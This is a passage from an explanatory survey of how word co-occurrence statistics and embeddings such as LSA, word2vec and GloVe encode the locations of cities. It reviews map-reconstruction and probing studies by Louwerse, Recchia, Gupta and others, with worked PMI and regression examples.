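# Word co-occurrence statistics as a source of geographic and temporal structure in text models

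## How word counts become vectors, and how a place or date is read from them

Two words co-occur when they appear in the same stretch of text, such as within a few words of each other or in the same paragraph. Linguists proposed in the 1950s that words with similar meanings appear near similar words (the distributional hypothesis). Computational linguists later used this idea to represent the meanings of words as vectors, or lists of numbers, computed from co-occurrence counts. The names of places that are close together also tend to appear near similar words, as do the names of people who lived at the same time, so the counts also contain some geographic and historical information.

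Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) showed that a simple regression could recover the coordinates of cities from the internal activations of Llama-2, a model trained only on text. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) tried the same sort of regression on older, far simpler word vectors, which are derived only from which words appear near each other. On cities the regression had not seen, it accounted for 71 percent of the variation in latitude with one set of vectors and 66 percent with another.

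### Counting words that appear together

Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe two common tables for counting co-occurrences, each with a different definition of occurring together. In a term-document table, each row is a word, each column is a document (a play, an article, a paragraph), and each cell holds the number of times the word occurs in that document. Two words co-occur if they appear in the same document. In a word-word table, the columns are also words, and each cell holds the number of times the column word occurs within a window around the row word, often four words to either side.

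The width of the window affects which words get similar vectors. With two words on either side, the nearest neighbors of "Hogwarts" are other fictional schools; with five, they are "Dumbledore" and "Malfoy". By the same logic, a narrow window should place a city near other cities, and a wider one should place it closer to words for subjects that come up in writing about it.

Raw counts have an obvious defect, which is that they mostly reflect how common a word is. "The" co-occurs with everything. Among city names, "New York" does nearly the same, and a map built on raw counts would pull every city toward it. The usual correction is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words appear together with how often they would do so by chance:

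$$\text{PMI}(a,b) = \log_2 \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

Here $P(a,b)$ is the share of text stretches that contain both words, and $P(a)$ and $P(b)$ are the shares that contain each one. Suppose a corpus has a million stretches, with "Memphis" in 1,000 of them, "Nashville" in 1,000 and "New York" in 20,000. If the names were distributed at random, Memphis and Nashville would appear together in 1,000 × 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 1 stretch on average, and Memphis and New York in 20.

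| Pair (invented counts) | Times together | Expected by chance | Ratio | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memphis and Nashville | 32 | 1 | 32 | 5 |
| Memphis and New York | 40 | 20 | 2 | 1 |

Raw counts place Memphis closer to New York, but PMI places it much closer to Nashville, which is 200 miles from Memphis. The correction can be just as large with real counts. In a small table that Jurafsky and Martin take from Wikipedia, "information" appears near "data" 3,982 times and "cherry" appears near "pie" only 442 times, but the PMI is 0.09 for the first pair and 4.38 for the second.

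PMI can exaggerate associations for rare words, which particularly affects the names of small places. If the invented corpus mentions a village only once, near the word Memphis, the village's PMI with Memphis is about 10, double Nashville's. One remedy is to raise the context word's counts to the power 0.75 before computing its probability, which slightly raises the probability of rare context words and so lowers their PMI. Two words that never occur together have a PMI of minus infinity, and negative values in general are unreliable unless the corpus is enormous. Many researchers therefore set all negative values to zero and call the result positive PMI.

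### Direct and indirect company

So far, the evidence that Memphis is near Nashville is that the two names appear together, which is called first-order co-occurrence. But a text collection also holds indirect evidence, because each row of the table records which words a word appears with, and two words can have similar rows even if they never appear together. In an invented example, the PMI values in the columns "Tennessee", "blues" and "Boeing" are (6, 4, 0) for Memphis, (6, 3, 0) for Nashville and (0, 1, 6) for Seattle. Similarity is usually measured by the cosine of the angle between two rows, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they have nothing in common. The cosine is 0.99 for Memphis and Nashville and 0.09 for Memphis and Seattle, and calculating it doesn't require any sentence that names two of the cities.

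Jurafsky and Martin call this second-order co-occurrence. The term "higher-order" covers both this and longer chains, which run through neighbors of neighbors. The distinction matters for geography because most pairs of mid-sized cities rarely appear in the same paragraph, while nearly every city appears in paragraphs with its state, its river and its industries.

### From long rows to short vectors

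A full row has as many entries as the vocabulary has words, typically tens of thousands, and most entries are zero. The methods that follow all replace the row with a vector of a few hundred numbers. They compute this vector in different ways, but their results are more similar than their inventors first thought.

Latent semantic analysis (LSA) is the oldest of these methods. Deerwester, Dumais and colleagues (1990) devised it for document search in *Indexing by Latent Semantic Analysis*, so that a query could find relevant texts that used different words. *Learning Human-like Knowledge by Singular Value Decomposition* (Landauer, Laham and Foltz, 1997) describes the procedure. The analyst counts how often each word occurs in each passage and puts the counts in a table. The analyst then replaces each count with its logarithm, scaled down for words that are spread evenly over all passages,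 because those words do little to distinguish one passage from another. Singular value decomposition rewrites the table as a sum of simple patterns, ordered by how much of the table each one accounts for. The analyst keeps only the strongest patterns, usually around 300, and a word's vector consists of its scores on them.

Because LSA keeps only 300 patterns and discards the rest, words that occur in similar passages have to share patterns. Two city names can therefore end up close together without ever appearing in the same passage. In *A Solution to Plato's Problem*, Landauer and Dumais (1997) trained LSA on about five million words of an encyclopedia. It correctly answered 64 percent of the synonym questions from a standard test of English, the same as the average applicant to US colleges from a non-English-speaking country. They attribute most of what LSA learned to indirect inference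 rather than direct co-occurrence.

Word2vec, released in 2013, trains a classifier instead of building a table of co-occurrence counts. In the version known as skip-gram with negative sampling, a program moves through the corpus one word at a time and trains the classifier to tell real neighbors from random words. Each word has two vectors, $w$ for when it is the target and $c$ for when it is the context. The classifier estimates the probability that a pair is real as $\sigma(w \cdot c)$, where $w \cdot c$ is the dot product and $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. When the program reaches "apricot jam", it moves the vectors of the two words slightly closer together. It also draws $k$ noise words at random, such as "Tolstoy" and "matrix", and moves their vectors slightly away from that of "apricot". After billions of these steps, the researcher discards the classifier and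 keeps the vectors.

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out what this training aims at. Write $\#(w,c)$ for the number of times a word and a context occur as a pair, $\#(w)$ and $\#(c)$ for their separate totals, and $|D|$ for the number of all pairs. The part of the training objective that concerns one pair is

$$\#(w,c)\,\log \sigma(w \cdot c) \;+\; k\,\frac{\#(w)\,\#(c)}{|D|}\,\log \sigma(-w \cdot c)$$

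The left-hand term rewards a high score for each real meeting. The right-hand term penalizes it for each time the pair is expected to turn up as noise. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best value of the dot product:

$$w \cdot c = \log \frac{\#(w,c)\,|D|}{\#(w)\,\#(c)} - \log k = \text{PMI}(w,c) - \log k$$

So skip-gram implicitly factorizes a table of PMI values, all shifted down by the same constant. It fits two sets of vectors so that their products reproduce that table. If we read the Memphis numbers as counts of pairs and set $k = 5$, the classifier is trained on 32 real pairs of Memphis with Nashville and about 5 noise pairs. The odds that such a pair is real are 6.4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 6.4 is 1.86. For Memphis with New York there are 40 real pairs and 100 noise pairs, and the logarithm of 0.4 is −0.92. These results equal the two PMI values in natural logarithms,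 3.47 and 0.69, minus the constant $\log 5$.

The result is exact only if the vectors are long enough for every product to take its ideal value independently of the others, which in the simplest case means as long as the vocabulary. According to *InfiniteWalk* (2020), Li and colleagues later relaxed the conditions. Vectors used in practice are much shorter. Levy and Goldberg trained on English Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 189,533 words, and with $k = 5$ the vectors fell short of the best possible value of the objective by 39 percent at 100 dimensions, 36 percent at 500 and 7 percent at 1,000. Training fits frequent pairs more closely because they weigh more in the objective. On tests of word similarity, vectors that Levy and Goldberg computed directly from the PMI table did about as well as word2vec's, but word2vec did better on grammatical analogies.

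What do short vectors keep, then? Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, draw on an earlier result of Karkada's that gives an answer. It concerns a close relative of the PMI table, with entries

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_i P_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_i P_j)}$$

This measure nearly equals PMI for pairs that co-occur about as often as chance predicts, and it levels off for the others. Memphis with New York scores 0.67 (PMI in natural logarithms: 0.69), and Memphis with Nashville scores 1.88 (PMI: 3.47). A pair that never co-occurs scores −2, where PMI would be negative infinity. A word embedding model learns the strongest patterns in the table of these scores, as many as its vectors have dimensions. LSA does much the same with its own table. A regional pattern therefore survives compression if it shapes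 enough of the table to rank among the top few hundred.

Levy and Goldberg's proof is about skip-gram, but the word2vec vectors that Barenholtz used, which Google trained on news text, come from the package's other algorithm, continuous bag-of-words. This algorithm predicts a word from the combined vectors of its neighbors. It still learns only from words and the words around them, so its vectors also reflect co-occurrence, but the formula from the proof does not automatically apply to them.

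GloVe goes back to an explicit table. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, start from the observation that ratios of co-occurrence probabilities carry more meaning than the probabilities themselves. In their six-billion-word corpus "solid" is 8.9 times as likely to appear near "ice" as near "steam", for "gas" the ratio is 0.085, and for "water", which goes with both, and "fashion", which goes with neither, it is close to 1. They derive from this a model that fits vectors to the logarithm of the raw count $X_{ij}$:

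$$w_i \cdot \tilde{w}_j + b_i + \tilde{b}_j \approx \log X_{ij}$$

GloVe's fit skips word pairs that never co-occur, which make up 75 to 95 percent of the table, and gives less weight to pairs that co-occur fewer than 100 times. It has no explicit correction for word frequency, but the two bias terms $b_i$ and $\tilde{b}_j$, one number per word, can supply it. If they settle at the logarithms of the words' own frequencies, up to a constant, the vectors are left to fit PMI. The biases do seem to settle near these values, since *Why So Down?* (2019) cites work from 2016 that found they correlate strongly with the log counts of single words. Skip-gram's objective is close to a weighted squared error around shifted PMI, a form that *Correspondence Analysis and PMI-Based Word Embeddings* (2024) presents alongside GloVe's. The two methods fit much the same quantity but weight the pairs differently.

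FastText extends word2vec to parts of words. It breaks "where" into the pieces "<wh", "whe", "her", "ere" and "re>", with angle brackets marking the word's edges, learns a vector for each piece and for the whole word, and adds them up. It can therefore build a vector for a word that was absent from training by using the word's pieces. For place names, this means the vectors can carry information from spelling as well as from co-occurrence between whole words. Volgograd and Kaliningrad share the pieces "gra", "rad" and "ad>", so a fastText vector could place an unfamiliar name ending in "-grad" in the Russian-speaking world from its spelling alone.

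All of these are static word vectors. The vector for "Paris" is the same whether the sentence is about the capital of France, the town in Texas or the prince of Troy, and it blends them according to how the corpus uses the name. (A static entity vector avoids the blend by giving each identified place or person its own vector.) A language model instead computes an activation, which is a list of numbers, for each token (a word or piece of a word) at each layer of the network. The activation depends on the context, so "Paris" can have a different activation after a sentence about Dallas than after one about Lyon. This makes activations richer and harder to interpret. As Barenholtz stresses, any structure in a GloVe vector must come from the co-occurrence statistics of its corpus. Structure in an activation may come from the same statistics or from something the layers compute from word order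 and longer passages, and decoding latitude from the activation does not show which.

### Reading out a map without labels

If a word's vector encodes a latitude or a birth year, the information is spread over many entries, and researchers have two ways to extract it.

One way to read locations from word vectors uses only the similarities between words. Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) applied it to US cities in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*. The researcher computes the cosine between every pair of city vectors, then runs multidimensional scaling (MDS) on the resulting table. MDS places one point per city on a plane and adjusts the points until the distances between them match the dissimilarities as closely as possible. The remaining mismatch is called the map's "stress". If three towns have dissimilarities of 3, 4 and 5, MDS draws a right triangle with no stress, but a map of fifty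 cities that resemble each other in hundreds of different respects will have some.

Rotating or reflecting the triangle leaves every distance unchanged, so the output doesn't show which direction is north. Louwerse and Zwaan acknowledge that MDS finds the dimensions and the researcher identifies them as latitude and longitude. Dates placed on a line have the same problem, because either end could be the earliest.

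Comparing such a map with an atlas therefore takes a method that can turn it first. Bidimensional regression does for points on a plane what ordinary regression does for single numbers. In its simplest form it predicts the true position $(x', y')$ from the map position $(x, y)$ by

$$x' = a_1 + b_1 x - b_2 y, \qquad y' = a_2 + b_2 x + b_1 y$$

The two $a$ terms shift the whole map, and the two $b$ terms rotate and resize it. A mirror image has to be flipped by hand first. The correlation $r$ then measures how close the cities are to their true positions. It is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 if the map is no better than placing every city at the center of the country.

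Only four numbers are fitted to the positions of all the cities together, so a good match with 50 cities is hard to get by chance. It means that geography is one of the main ways city names resemble or differ from each other in the text. A bad match is less informative, because cities also resemble each other in size, industry and whether they have a football team. If those similarities are stronger, the two available dimensions will reflect them instead, even when the vectors contain plenty of geographic information.

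### Reading out a coordinate with labels

The other way is to tell a regression the right answers for some of the cities and see whether it can work out the rest. This is a linear probe. It predicts latitude as $\hat{y} = w \cdot x + b$, where $x$ is now the city's vector and $w$ is a list of weights, one for each entry. The ridge version, which Barenholtz used, chooses the weights that minimize

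$$\sum_i (y_i - w \cdot x_i - b)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The sum is the squared error on the training cities, and the last term penalizes large weights. Without this penalty, a regression with 300 weights and about 80 training cities, as in Barenholtz's study, can fit any set of latitudes, even shuffled ones. For the same reason, only the score on held-out cities, not the fit on the training cities, counts as evidence.

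That score is R², which is 1 minus the probe's squared error divided by the squared error of always guessing the mean. Say three held-out cities lie at 10, 30 and 50 degrees north. Guessing 30 for all of them gives a total squared error of 800. A probe that predicts 20, 30 and 45 has an error of 125 and an R² of 0.84. A probe that predicts them in reverse order, as 50, 30 and 10, has an error of 3,200 and an R² of −3. So R² can be negative, which means that what the probe learned from the training cities made its predictions for the held-out cities worse than guessing the mean.

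A probe's labels establish which direction is north, which MDS cannot do. A probe is also far more sensitive, because it can pick out one faint direction among 300 and ignore everything else about the cities. This sensitivity means that a high R² reveals less about the vectors than a good label-free map does. It shows that latitude can be computed as a weighted sum of a vector's components, but not that latitude is a prominent feature of the vectors or that a language model with such activations ever uses it.

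A probe can also score well without finding anything as fine-grained as a coordinate. Suppose the researcher holds out Lyon and leaves Paris and Marseille in the training set. A probe that has found only a direction for "French" could assign Lyon the average latitude of those two cities, about 46.1 degrees north, which is close to Lyon's actual latitude of 45.8.

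## Maps of cities recovered from newspaper text

Researchers were drawing maps from word counts more than a decade before Gurnee and Tegmark's work on Llama-2. Louwerse, Cai and colleagues (2006), in *Cognitively inspired NLP-based knowledge representations*, tested LSA on spatial and temporal relations, using French cities for the spatial ones. Three years later, Louwerse and Zwaan studied American cities in much more detail, and several later studies build on their procedure. They hypothesized that "cities that are located together are debated together", even in texts unrelated to geography.

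### Fifty cities and three newspapers

The texts were random samples of the Wall Street Journal, the New York Times and the Los Angeles Times from 1994 to 1996. Louwerse and Zwaan dropped paragraphs of fewer than 100 words to give LSA enough context, and kept 31,000 to 43,000 paragraphs per newspaper. They meant to use the 50 largest US cities, but mistakenly included Louisville, Mesa and Colorado Springs instead of Pittsburgh, Toledo and San Juan.

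Louwerse and Zwaan took the same steps for each newspaper. LSA reduced the table of words by paragraphs to 300 dimensions, and the cosines between all pairs of city vectors formed a 50-by-50 table. To get distances for MDS, they treated each city's list of 50 cosines as a position and computed the straight-line distance between positions, so two cities count as close if they resemble the same other cities. MDS then placed the cities on a plane. The plane accounted for 51 to 62 percent of the variation in these distances, so it left out much of how the cities differ in the text.

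The table below gives the correlations between the resulting maps and the cities' true positions. The last column is the $r$ from bidimensional regression.

| Newspaper | Words (millions) | Longitude | Latitude | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal | 3.0 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| New York Times | 4.9 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Los Angeles Times | 3.9 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.43 |

The last column is the one to rely on, because the axes of an MDS map need not run east–west and north–south.

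Bidimensional regression rotates and rescales a map to match an atlas, so even randomly placed points fit a little. Thrash, Giannopoulos and Schinazi (2014), in *Bidimensional regression*, fitted random sets of points to each other and got an average R² of about 0.10 with 10 points and 0.03 with 40. These averages follow the formula $1/(n-1)$ for $n$ points, which gives 0.02 for 50 cities. The weakest newspaper map, from the New York Times, has an R² of 0.08 (the square of 0.28), and random points would fit at least that well about one time in fifty. For the other two maps, the probability is below one in ten thousand.

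The maps contain real geographic information but are too inaccurate for navigation. Placing all 50 cities, including Honolulu, at their average position gives a root-mean-square error of about 1,000 miles. By rough arithmetic, an $r$ of 0.53 reduces that error to about 900 miles, and an $r$ of 0.28 leaves it near 1,000 miles.

One problem is that LSA processes names only as strings of letters. "New York" has a cosine of 0.88 with "New Orleans", but also 0.57 with "new house". "Washington" can be the city or the state. None of the 50 words closest to "Seattle" is among the 50 closest to "Portland", the nearest other large city on the list. Given these problems, Louwerse and Zwaan find it remarkable that any correlation emerges.

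They also checked whether any of the 300 LSA dimensions already tracked latitude or longitude before MDS. The three strongest dimensions correlated with latitude or longitude at 0.24 at most. The best match among all 300 had a correlation of 0.41 to 0.49 for longitude and 0.27 to 0.37 for latitude, but it was a different dimension in each newspaper. With 50 cities and 300 dimensions, chance alone would produce a best correlation of around 0.4. No single LSA dimension represents longitude, and the geography appears only when one compares whole vectors.

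### Famous cities, obscure cities and home regions

Newspapers tend to mention larger cities more often. The correlation between mentions and population was 0.85 for the Wall Street Journal, 0.84 for the New York Times and 0.61 for the Los Angeles Times. New York must account for some of the correlation in the first two papers, because it is far ahead of the other cities in both population and mentions. Some cities don't fit the pattern. The Los Angeles Times sample contains "Washington" 2,404 times and "Los Angeles" 948 times. Virginia Beach, with almost 400,000 residents, appears twice in the New York Times sample.

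Two occurrences give LSA very little data, and the maps seem to be worse for less-mentioned cities. In the New York Times, the joint fit was 0.24 for the 33 least-mentioned cities and 0.59 for the seven most-mentioned. In the Wall Street Journal, it was 0.49 for the 40 least-mentioned and 0.66 for the five most-mentioned. In the Los Angeles Times, it rose from 0.20 for the least-mentioned cities to 0.58 for a middle group of ten, then fell to 0.41 for the five most-mentioned.

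The figures for the top groups mean little, because by the rule above five random points have an average R² of 0.25, or an $r$ of 0.5. In two of the three newspapers, random points would match the low fit for the rarest group about one time in five, so most of the geography in those two maps must come from the better-known cities, or from the contrast between them and the rest.

Louwerse and Zwaan also tested whether the map recovered from a newspaper's text is more accurate for nearby cities, and found the opposite. The Los Angeles Times map had the largest errors for western cities and the smallest for the Northeast and Midwest, and the maps from the two New York papers had the reverse pattern. This differs from what the geographer Waldo Tobler proposed for people in 1970, that their errors about places grow with distance from where they live. It matches later studies of people, which found,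 for example, that Texans had more biased ideas about the location of Mexican cities than Canadians in Alberta did.

This finding is less reliable than the correlations because of how Louwerse and Zwaan measured error. They rescaled the true coordinates and the map's coordinates to run from 0 to 100, then subtracted one from the other. Boston and Honolulu are the ends of the true longitude scale, so the mainland takes up only 60 percent of it. A map that puts Honolulu close to California will therefore show large errors for western cities even if it has all of them in the right order. This could be part of the reason the newspapers' maps differ by region.

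### The dateline problem

News stories often open with the place they were filed from, as in "MEMPHIS, Tenn." If Memphis and Nashville are similar in LSA only because "Tenn." follows both, the maps reflect editors' habit of printing state names and give much less support to the idea that writers discuss neighboring cities together. Louwerse and Zwaan raised this objection themselves, but they could not rule it out by inspecting LSA because its 300 dimensions do not show which words made two cities similar.

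Louwerse and Zwaan addressed this by using a different and far larger source, Google's Web 1T collection, which lists short word sequences from a trillion words of web text and the frequency of each. They counted how often two of the 50 cities appeared in the same sequence of four or five words, then applied MDS to the table of counts. The table included only city names, so a shared state name could not make two cities look alike.

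The map correlated with longitude at 0.36 and with latitude at 0.32. The joint fit was 0.32, which is within the newspapers' range, although the map accounted for only 23 percent of the variation in the table of counts. It also required 250,000 times as much text, because direct co-occurrences are so rare. The map used raw counts rather than PMI values, which probably reduced its accuracy somewhat.

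Web counts can produce a map without datelines, but datelines may still have improved the newspaper maps. A five-word sequence containing two cities is likely to be a list or a route ("from Dallas to Houston"), so the web result is weak evidence about ordinary discussion. *Reconstructing Maps from Text*, part of the same line of work on news and novels, later controlled co-occurrence experimentally to test whether city names must appear together at all.

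### What students in Memphis drew

For comparison, Louwerse and Zwaan asked 28 undergraduates at the University of Memphis to mark the same cities on a sheet of paper. The sheet had two axes and a square that stood for the United States, with no borders or states. Averaged over the students, the positions correlated with true longitude at 0.81 and with true latitude at 0.83, significantly better than any of the newspapers. (Averaging helps, since it cancels individual mistakes.)

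On the joint measure, however, the students scored only 0.56, which did not differ significantly from the newspapers' 0.28 to 0.53. Louwerse and Zwaan's description of the two kinds of estimate as akin depends on this measure. The students' score is oddly low given how well they did on each axis. The square may partly explain this, because the United States is much wider than it is tall, and a regression that allows only one scale for both directions gives a squashed map a lower score.

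The newspaper maps also accounted for 16 to 35 percent of the variance in the students' placements along each axis. Louwerse and Zwaan suggest that people may learn some of their geography from reading. But the newspaper maps and the students' maps would resemble each other however the students learned their geography, because both resemble the real country.

The population guesses are better evidence for their suggestion. The guesses correlated at 0.51 with the census figures and at 0.67 to 0.69 with the number of times each newspaper mentioned the city. The students put Boston at 1.7 million people, almost three times the census figure in the study, and Boston appears more often in the New York Times sample than Chicago or Los Angeles. People appear to judge a city's size partly by how much they hear about it, though television would have the same effect as newspapers.

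### The Chinese room and the Chinese route

*The Chinese Route Argument* (Louwerse, Hutchinson and Cai, 2012) repeated the procedure in two other languages and connected it to a philosophical dispute. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a person in a closed room who handles Chinese symbols without knowing Chinese. Searle argued that the person does not understand the symbols, however skillfully he handles them. Many cognitive scientists conclude from this that words get their meaning from perception and action, and that a method such as LSA, which relates words only to other words, cannot give them meaning.

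In Louwerse and colleagues' version of the Chinese room, an English speaker has only a Chinese newspaper and cannot tell what any of the words refer to. But if the words for cities are arranged in the text much as the cities are arranged on the ground, he needs outside help with only a few of them to work out where the others are. Louwerse and colleagues accept that some symbols have to be connected to the world in another way, but they argue against the stronger view that patterns among symbols contribute nothing to meaning.

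The Chinese texts were 165 books, mostly history, philosophy and economics, with some novels. Books have no datelines, so they address the dateline problem better than the web counts do. For 48 of China's largest cities, the LSA map correlated with latitude at 0.64 and with longitude at 0.33. The joint fit was 0.57, compared with an average of 0.13 for a thousand random pairings. Arabic books and news produced a joint fit of 0.53 for 50 Middle Eastern cities. In both languages, how often a city was mentioned correlated with its population, at 0.47 and 0.61. A similar study had already found the same kind of structure for the invented places of Tolkien's Middle Earth.

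Louwerse and colleagues doubt that sentences such as "Beijing is north of Shanghai" explain the maps, because their texts were so varied and because LSA is barely sensitive to such cues. The second reason is a good one, since LSA counts the words in a paragraph without regard to their order and so represents "Beijing is north of Shanghai" and "Shanghai is north of Beijing" identically.

The study prints the map coordinates of every city, which show where its map, with a fit of 0.57, matches real geography and where it doesn't. The industrial cities of the northeast (Shenyang, Changchun, Anshan, Benxi) correctly form a tight group. But Beijing lies right beside Shanghai, which is more than 1,000 km away, and almost at the opposite edge of the map from Tangshan, which is 150 km away. Hong Kong and Kowloon, separated only by a harbor, are four times as far apart on the map as Beijing and Shanghai.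 The map's two dimensions seem to reflect prominence as well as location, and among the most famous cities prominence often has the larger effect.

One of the apparent errors in the text-derived map comes from the study's table of coordinates. The table gives Rongcheng (荣成) the coordinates of a place in Guangdong, in the far south, but the city written with those characters is on the Shandong peninsula, more than 1,500 km farther north. The map puts it almost exactly on top of Qingdao, another Shandong port.

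The Arabic map mostly sorts cities by country. (The study describes its cities as coming from Arabic-speaking countries, but the table includes 19 in Iran and two in Afghanistan.) On the axis that correlates with longitude, all 31 cities outside Iran have negative values and 18 of the 19 Iranian cities have values above 0.75. Iran is in the east of the region, so this division alone produces a correlation with longitude. Within Iran, the correlation between this axis and longitude is about zero.

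The other axis separates Iraqi cities from Saudi and Syrian ones but barely separates Saudi cities from Syrian ones. Dammam, on the Persian Gulf, appears next to Aleppo, in northern Syria, on the map. A map can therefore have a joint fit of 0.53 with the countries roughly in place but almost no order within them. National borders cannot explain the Chinese map, but provinces and regions could have the same effect there.

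### Finding an unknown place from known ones

In *Grounding the Ungrounded* (2014), Recchia and Louwerse tested how much the maps could be improved. They used the same three newspapers and 50 US cities, this time with up to 100,000 documents per newspaper, and varied the LSA settings one at a time. Leaving out short documents helped most, raising the average joint fit over the three newspapers to 0.66, compared with 0.41 in the original study. Using 200 dimensions worked better than the customary 300. About 20,000 documents were enough for a respectable map.

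The gain may be smaller than it seems. Recchia and Louwerse chose the best settings by their results on the same 50 cities, and poor settings gave fits as low as 0.24. They also used the affine version of bidimensional regression, which can stretch the two axes by different amounts and skew them, so it always fits at least as well as the simple version. The R package they used, *BiDimRegression*, offers both. By the same rough arithmetic as before, a fit of 0.66 still leaves a typical error of about 800 miles.

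But a reader who comes across an unfamiliar town usually knows where some other places are. Recchia and Louwerse give the example of a passage that mentions Hayward along with San Francisco, Oakland and Berkeley. Someone who knows where the other three are can guess that Hayward is in the Bay Area. To imitate this, they treated one of the 50 cities as unknown and fixed the other 49 at their true coordinates. They used the text only to estimate the distances between the unknown city and the others, converting LSA cosines to a comparable scale. A version of MDS that accepts fixed points then found the best position for the unknown city.

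After they had done this for each city in turn, the estimates fitted the true map at 0.68 with the best settings, barely above the best label-free fit of 0.66. But changing the minimum document length affected this method much less. Its fits stayed between 0.63 and 0.68, while those of the label-free maps ranged from 0.24 to 0.66.

Their last method dropped both LSA and MDS. They collected 1,283 US places with at least 20,000 residents, leaving out names that two such places share and names that are also English words in the Scrabble dictionary, a rule that excludes Mobile, Alabama. The 50 cities again played the unknowns. For each one, the procedure was as follows:

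1. Compute its PMI with every known place, from four- and five-word sequences in Google's web collection.
2. Take the $k$ known places with the highest PMI.
3. Find the city closest to this group as a whole, and discard any member more than 600 miles from it.
4. Average the latitudes and longitudes of the rest.

If an unknown city's strongest partners were three towns in Tennessee and one in Oregon, the third step would remove the one in Oregon and the estimate would fall in Tennessee. The joint fit was between 0.78 and 0.91, depending on $k$. The average distance from the true location was smallest with ten partners. Recchia and Louwerse do not give that distance in miles, but a fit of 0.91 would correspond to a typical error of roughly 400 miles, less than half the error from placing every city at the center.

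These results don't show that counting pairs is better than LSA, because the last method had far more text and 26 times as many known places. Recchia and Louwerse present it only as proof that accurate estimates are possible. Apart from having more data, the method needs only a few strong associations per city and can ignore the similarities in size and fame that distort a label-free map. Its estimates were also closest to the Memphis students' drawings, with a median correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.54 to 0.57 for the label-free maps.

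In *Archaeology Through Computational Linguistics*, Recchia and Louwerse (2015) applied similar methods to undeciphered inscriptions from the Indus Valley Civilization. They found that statistics of the signs predicted the relative locations of excavation sites, and they used these statistics to estimate where four sealings of unknown origin came from.

### North, south and mirror images

A coarse map that is clearly better than chance can still be upside down or mirrored, because MDS does not determine its orientation. The order of the axes also varies, with the first MDS dimension tracking longitude for the United States and latitude for China.

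Louwerse and colleagues write that a reader who knows the location of one city, Ürümqi, and knows that the other words are city names can work out where the others are. But one known city fixes only a single point, around which the map can still turn, grow or shrink. A second fixes the angle and the scale, and a third, off the line through the first two, is needed to rule out the mirror image. The outline of China might supply some of this information, but it also comes from outside the text.

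Gatti, Marelli and colleagues (2022), in *Spatial Representations Without Spatial Computations*, describe the earlier maps as recovering relative structure without directions. They try to get the directions from text as well, by comparing each city's vector with those of the words for the four cardinal points. Recchia and Louwerse's methods avoid the problem by using the text to determine which places a city belongs near and taking the directions from places with known coordinates.

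## Predicting coordinates and national statistics from static word vectors

A linear probe also learns its directions from places with known coordinates, so what each axis represents is already known. Anyone can compare its predictions for unseen places with an atlas and measure the error in kilometers.

Regression also recovers far more geographic information than cosine similarity does from the same vectors. *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes* (Gupta, Boleda and colleagues, 2015) compared the two approaches on 329 cities held out from the regression's training data. The cosine between two city vectors correlated at −0.45 with the distance between the cities (negative because nearby cities have more similar vectors). Distances between the predicted positions correlated at 0.88 with the true distances.

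### From coordinates to calling codes

Gupta and colleagues tested whether vectors learned from text contain the kind of facts that databases store. They took the facts from FreeBase, a public database, and used static entity vectors that Google had trained with skip-gram on 100 billion words of news. Each vector has 1,000 dimensions. Google describes these entity vectors as "more precise and disambiguated" than its word vectors.

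The data covered 260 countries, including some that no longer exist, and 1,645 cities. For the countries, FreeBase supplied 707 numeric attributes, many of them the same statistic in different years, and 247 yes-or-no attributes, such as membership of the World Bank. Gupta and colleagues trained a separate logistic regression for each attribute on 60 percent of the places, used 20 percent to choose settings and tested on the remaining 20 percent. Because the regression's output always lies between 0 and 1, they rescaled each numeric attribute to that range and used the output as the predicted value.

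Numeric predictions were scored by rank. The score is the median number of places by which the test countries' predictions were out of position in the full list of countries, divided by the length of the list. A score of 0 is perfect.

| Attribute of countries | Regression on vectors | Guessing the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Latitude and longitude | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| GDP per capita | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Telephone calling code | 0.12 | 0.27 |
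| Fertility rate | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Life expectancy | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Total GDP | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Population | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Numeric ISO country code | 0.26 | 0.23 |

The average error over all numeric attributes was 0.22 for countries and 0.25 for cities, compared with 0.35 for guessing the mean. Gupta and colleagues also trained a regression on the FreeBase attributes themselves, as an upper bound on performance. Its error was still 0.14 for countries and 0.21 for cities, so the method loses accuracy even when the answer is in its input.

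They explain the order of the table by saying that some attributes have more "contextual support" than others. People write about rich countries differently from poor ones, so the words around a country's name reflect its GDP per capita. Those words reflect total GDP less strongly, because India's large total and Luxembourg's small one indicate little about life in either country. ISO codes are roughly alphabetical, so the surrounding words don't reflect them at all.

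Country calling codes follow geography, though they look arbitrary. Codes that start with 2 are mostly African, and those that start with 3 or 4 are mostly European. A probe that can recover a country's region can therefore predict its calling code without any text about telephones. A probe could predict GDP per capita the same way, since knowing only that a country is in Western Europe or West Africa is enough to rank it fairly well. Gupta and colleagues think the vectors also contain subtler information, and cite fertility, which is higher in France and Finland than in Germany and Italy. But they don't report how the regression ranked those four countries or compare it with a guess based on region alone.

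The population score is weaker than it looks. The mean population is a poor guess at any country's rank, because a few very populous countries pull it far above the typical value. Placing every country in the middle of the list would put half of them no more than a quarter of the list away from their true position, for a score of about 0.25, which is also the regression's score for population. The scale may partly explain the regression's poor result. If China's population counts as 1, a country of ten million people is below 0.01, so tiny errors can greatly change the ranking. Still, these results are good evidence that the vectors encode GDP per capita, directly or through region, and almost no evidence that they encode population.

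Even coordinates were less accurate for countries than the table suggests. The predicted distances between test countries correlated with the true ones at only 0.49. A rank score based on the median does not reflect how large the worst half of the errors are, but one misplaced country distorts its distances to all the others. Some mistakes look cultural. The regression put Nauru and French Polynesia in the Indian Ocean, near the more famous islands of Mauritius and the Seychelles, and shifted Panama and Nicaragua toward South America.

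### Which vectors give the best map

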